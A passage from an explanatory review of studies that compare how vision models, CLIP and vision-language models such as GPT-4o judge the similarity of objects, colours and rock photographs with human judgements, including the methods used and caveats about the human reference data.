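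The network had the information needed for the human answer, but the distances between its embeddings gave a different one. A score after a fitted transform therefore shows what researchers can recover from a network with the help of human data. Testing whether the network's original geometry is human-like requires the untransformed embeddings. The ranking of models can depend on this choice. For example, models trained on captions were among the worst on triplets that depend on vehicles before the transform, but were among the best for almost every concept after it.

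A transform fitted only to people's odd-one-out choices among random objects can also discard structure, because those choices mostly reflect broad categories. It could bring all dogs closer together, for example, while losing differences between breeds. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, a 2023 paper, points out this problem and adds a second training goal to preserve which images were close together in the original network.

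### Broad categories and individual objects

*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 networks with the THINGS data without fitting a transform. RSA correlations differed little between types of training. They were around 0.4 for networks trained on labels and for those trained to match different views of the same image, and around 0.5 for CLIP.

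Unsupervised alignment separated the models more clearly. CLIP models were better at matching both individual objects and categories. The best of them matched about 50% of objects to one in the right category, compared with about 15% by chance. Networks trained without labels or captions were at chance on both tasks.

Some of these failures may come from the search for the best alignment. Several CLIP models were also at chance when the team used the solution with the smallest mismatch, but matched around 10% of objects in the best of 500 solutions. Selecting that best solution requires knowing the right answers, so the result isn't fully unsupervised. Even by this standard, no network trained without labels or captions matched more than 1.5% of objects, although some reached about 25% for categories. A separate cluster analysis also found human-like categories in these networks. They therefore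 seem to learn to separate animals from tools without arranging individual animals and tools as people do.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for structure that models share. For each of 162 models, they calculated similarities among 22,248 THINGS photographs and split these similarities into 50 non-negative dimensions. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models.

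Raters found a common concept, sometimes together with a common appearance, in 80% of the widely shared dimensions, but could not interpret 78% of the dimensions specific to one model. The more widely shared half of each model's dimensions also predicted human odd-one-out choices more accurately, averaging 42% compared with 37% for the other half.

Both figures are far below the noise ceiling, so the dimensions that models share are not necessarily ones that people use. The model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to the models' similarities as the shared ones. This may help explain why a fitted transform improves the match so much, since it can reduce the influence of dimensions that people don't use.

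No single factor explained which models had more shared dimensions. Architecture, size and the amount of ImageNet data had no clear effect. Among networks that differed only in their training task, those trained to recognise objects or scenes had the most shared dimensions, and those trained on tasks such as denoising had the fewest. Akbarinia found a similar ranking for colour categories in networks from the same project.

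### Colour and objects in the same models

A model that matches people's judgements of colour similarity does not necessarily match their judgements of object similarity. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models two odd-one-out tasks, one with 120 triplets of colours common in charts and one with 500 object triplets from THINGS. The table shows how often four of the models agreed with the human choice.

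| Model | Colours | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-base | 70% | 43% |
| MAE-base | 64% | 36% |
| CLIP-B | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74% | 56% |

DINOv2 was the best encoder on colours and CLIP the best on objects. The masked autoencoder did fairly well on colours but was close to chance on objects. It also had one of the lowest correlations in Takahashi and colleagues' study, at about 0.1, although masked autoencoders did best in Igali and Shamoi's colour comparison. A model can evidently preserve an image's colours without organising objects the way humans do.

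The vision-language models varied widely in how often they agreed with people. GPT-5 agreed on 73% of the colour triplets, but the later GPT-5.4 agreed on only 45%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 32%, less than the 35% it would have got by always choosing the same position. These low scores may reflect how the models produced their answers, since even an encoder's plain distances can match people's choices much more often.

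The 86% that Athreya and Malladi use as the ceiling for objects measures how consistently one person repeats a choice. If each target is a single person's answer, the right ceiling for a model is about 68%, which is much closer to GPT-5.5's 56%. If the targets are majority choices, neither 86% nor 68% is the limit.

### A space of rocks from model ratings

People also learn natural categories, such as types of rock. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues at Indiana University (2025) asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of each pair of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9, which took 64,620 ratings per model. They turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional map, then rotated and stretched it to fit a map based on human ratings. The dimensions of the human map include lightness, grain size, shininess and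 red–green hue.

They then used each map to predict how people had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories after training. Their categorisation model assumes that people compare a rock with remembered examples. The similarity between rocks i and j falls with their distance d on the map, and the probability of choosing category J depends on the total similarity to its examples:

s_ij = exp(−c d_ij)

P(J) = (Σ s_ij over J)^γ / Σ_K (Σ s_ik over K)^γ

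With γ = 1, a rock with a total similarity of 3 to the granite examples and 1 to all other examples combined has a 75% chance of being called granite. The researchers fitted c, γ and a rate of random guessing. They also tried a larger version with five more human-rated dimensions and an adjustable weight for every dimension.

| Source of the map | Average correlation with human dimensions | Correlation for red–green hue | Variance in sorting explained | With five extra dimensions |
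|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP embeddings | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 embeddings | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

Hue was the weakest dimension for GPT-4o and several other models. But GPT-4o's correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80 when the researchers gave its map ten dimensions before fitting it to the human one. This suggests that its ratings contained hue information, most of which was lost in the smaller map.

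The maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted human sorting better than the map from human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings are a less noisy version of human judgement, since most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings. Suppose the true average similarities have a variance of 4 and a single human rating adds random error with a variance of 4. Single ratings would then correlate with the true averages at √(4/8) = 0.71, while ratings from a model whose errors have a variance of 1 would correlate at √(4/5) = 0.89. Averaging ten human ratings per pair would reduce the error variance to 0.4 and raise the human correlation to 0.95, above the model's.

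The researchers also computed each GPT-4o rating as an average of up to 20 possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. This averaging smooths out arbitrary choices between, say, 4 and 5. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 4 gave single whole numbers and still beat the human map.

Noise is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't test it. The map already averages out much of the noise because it uses 64,620 pairs to place 360 rocks in eight dimensions. Qwen's map matched the human dimensions slightly better than GPT-4o's but predicted sorting much worse, so closeness to the human map can't explain GPT-4o's success.

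GPT-4o may instead have recognised types of rock. If it rated two pieces of granite as more alike because both were granite, its map would place members of a category close together, which would help to predict the answers of people who had learned those categories. The last column fits this explanation, because adding the five extra dimensions, which the researchers had chosen to help distinguish the categories, nearly removed GPT-4o's lead. Collecting ten or more human ratings for a sample of pairs would test the noise explanation, and teaching people invented categories that cut across the geological ones would test whether recognising rock types explains the lead.

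### When the human reference is also a model

Researchers can compare a model's colour distances directly with people's ratings of every pair of colours. The 1,854 THINGS objects form 1.7 million pairs, too many to rate individually, so Takahashi and colleagues used similarities from a model fitted to odd-one-out choices. The human reference therefore depends on that model's assumptions, such as the rule that no dimension has negative values. Mahner and colleagues imposed the same rule when they split the networks' similarities into dimensions, so it could account for part of any resemblance between the two sets of dimensions. The rule can't explain why dimensions recur across trained networks, however, because pixel values and untrained networks scored near zero on the same measure.

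The number of dimensions is particularly uncertain. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports that the five best models of people's judgements had between five and nine dimensions, depending on the settings. Yet they produced nearly the same similarities, which correlated on average at 0.92 with those of the best model. Comparing distances is therefore safer than comparing the number of dimensions or their names. The same caution applies to the 36 dimensions that *Core dimensions of human material perception* derives from over 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs.

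New participants can check whether the dimensions mean anything to people. In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, 21 people who had not seen the dimensions rated videos on each one. The similarities calculated from their ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the fitted model.

The instructions also matter more for objects than for colour patches, because "similar" can refer to appearance, use or setting. For example, a banana is similar to a crescent moon in shape but to an apple in use. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged the same 190 objects by their visible properties, their function or where they are usually found. A vision model could match one of these sets of judgements and not the others.

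Human reference data sometimes include a vision model's predictions. The original THINGS dimensions cover one photograph of each object, so a red apple and a green one would get the same values. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* extends them to the other photographs using predictions from CLIP. This is reasonable for studying the brain, but testing CLIP against the extended dimensions would partly compare CLIP with itself. Scoring models on people's original choices, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, avoids this problem.
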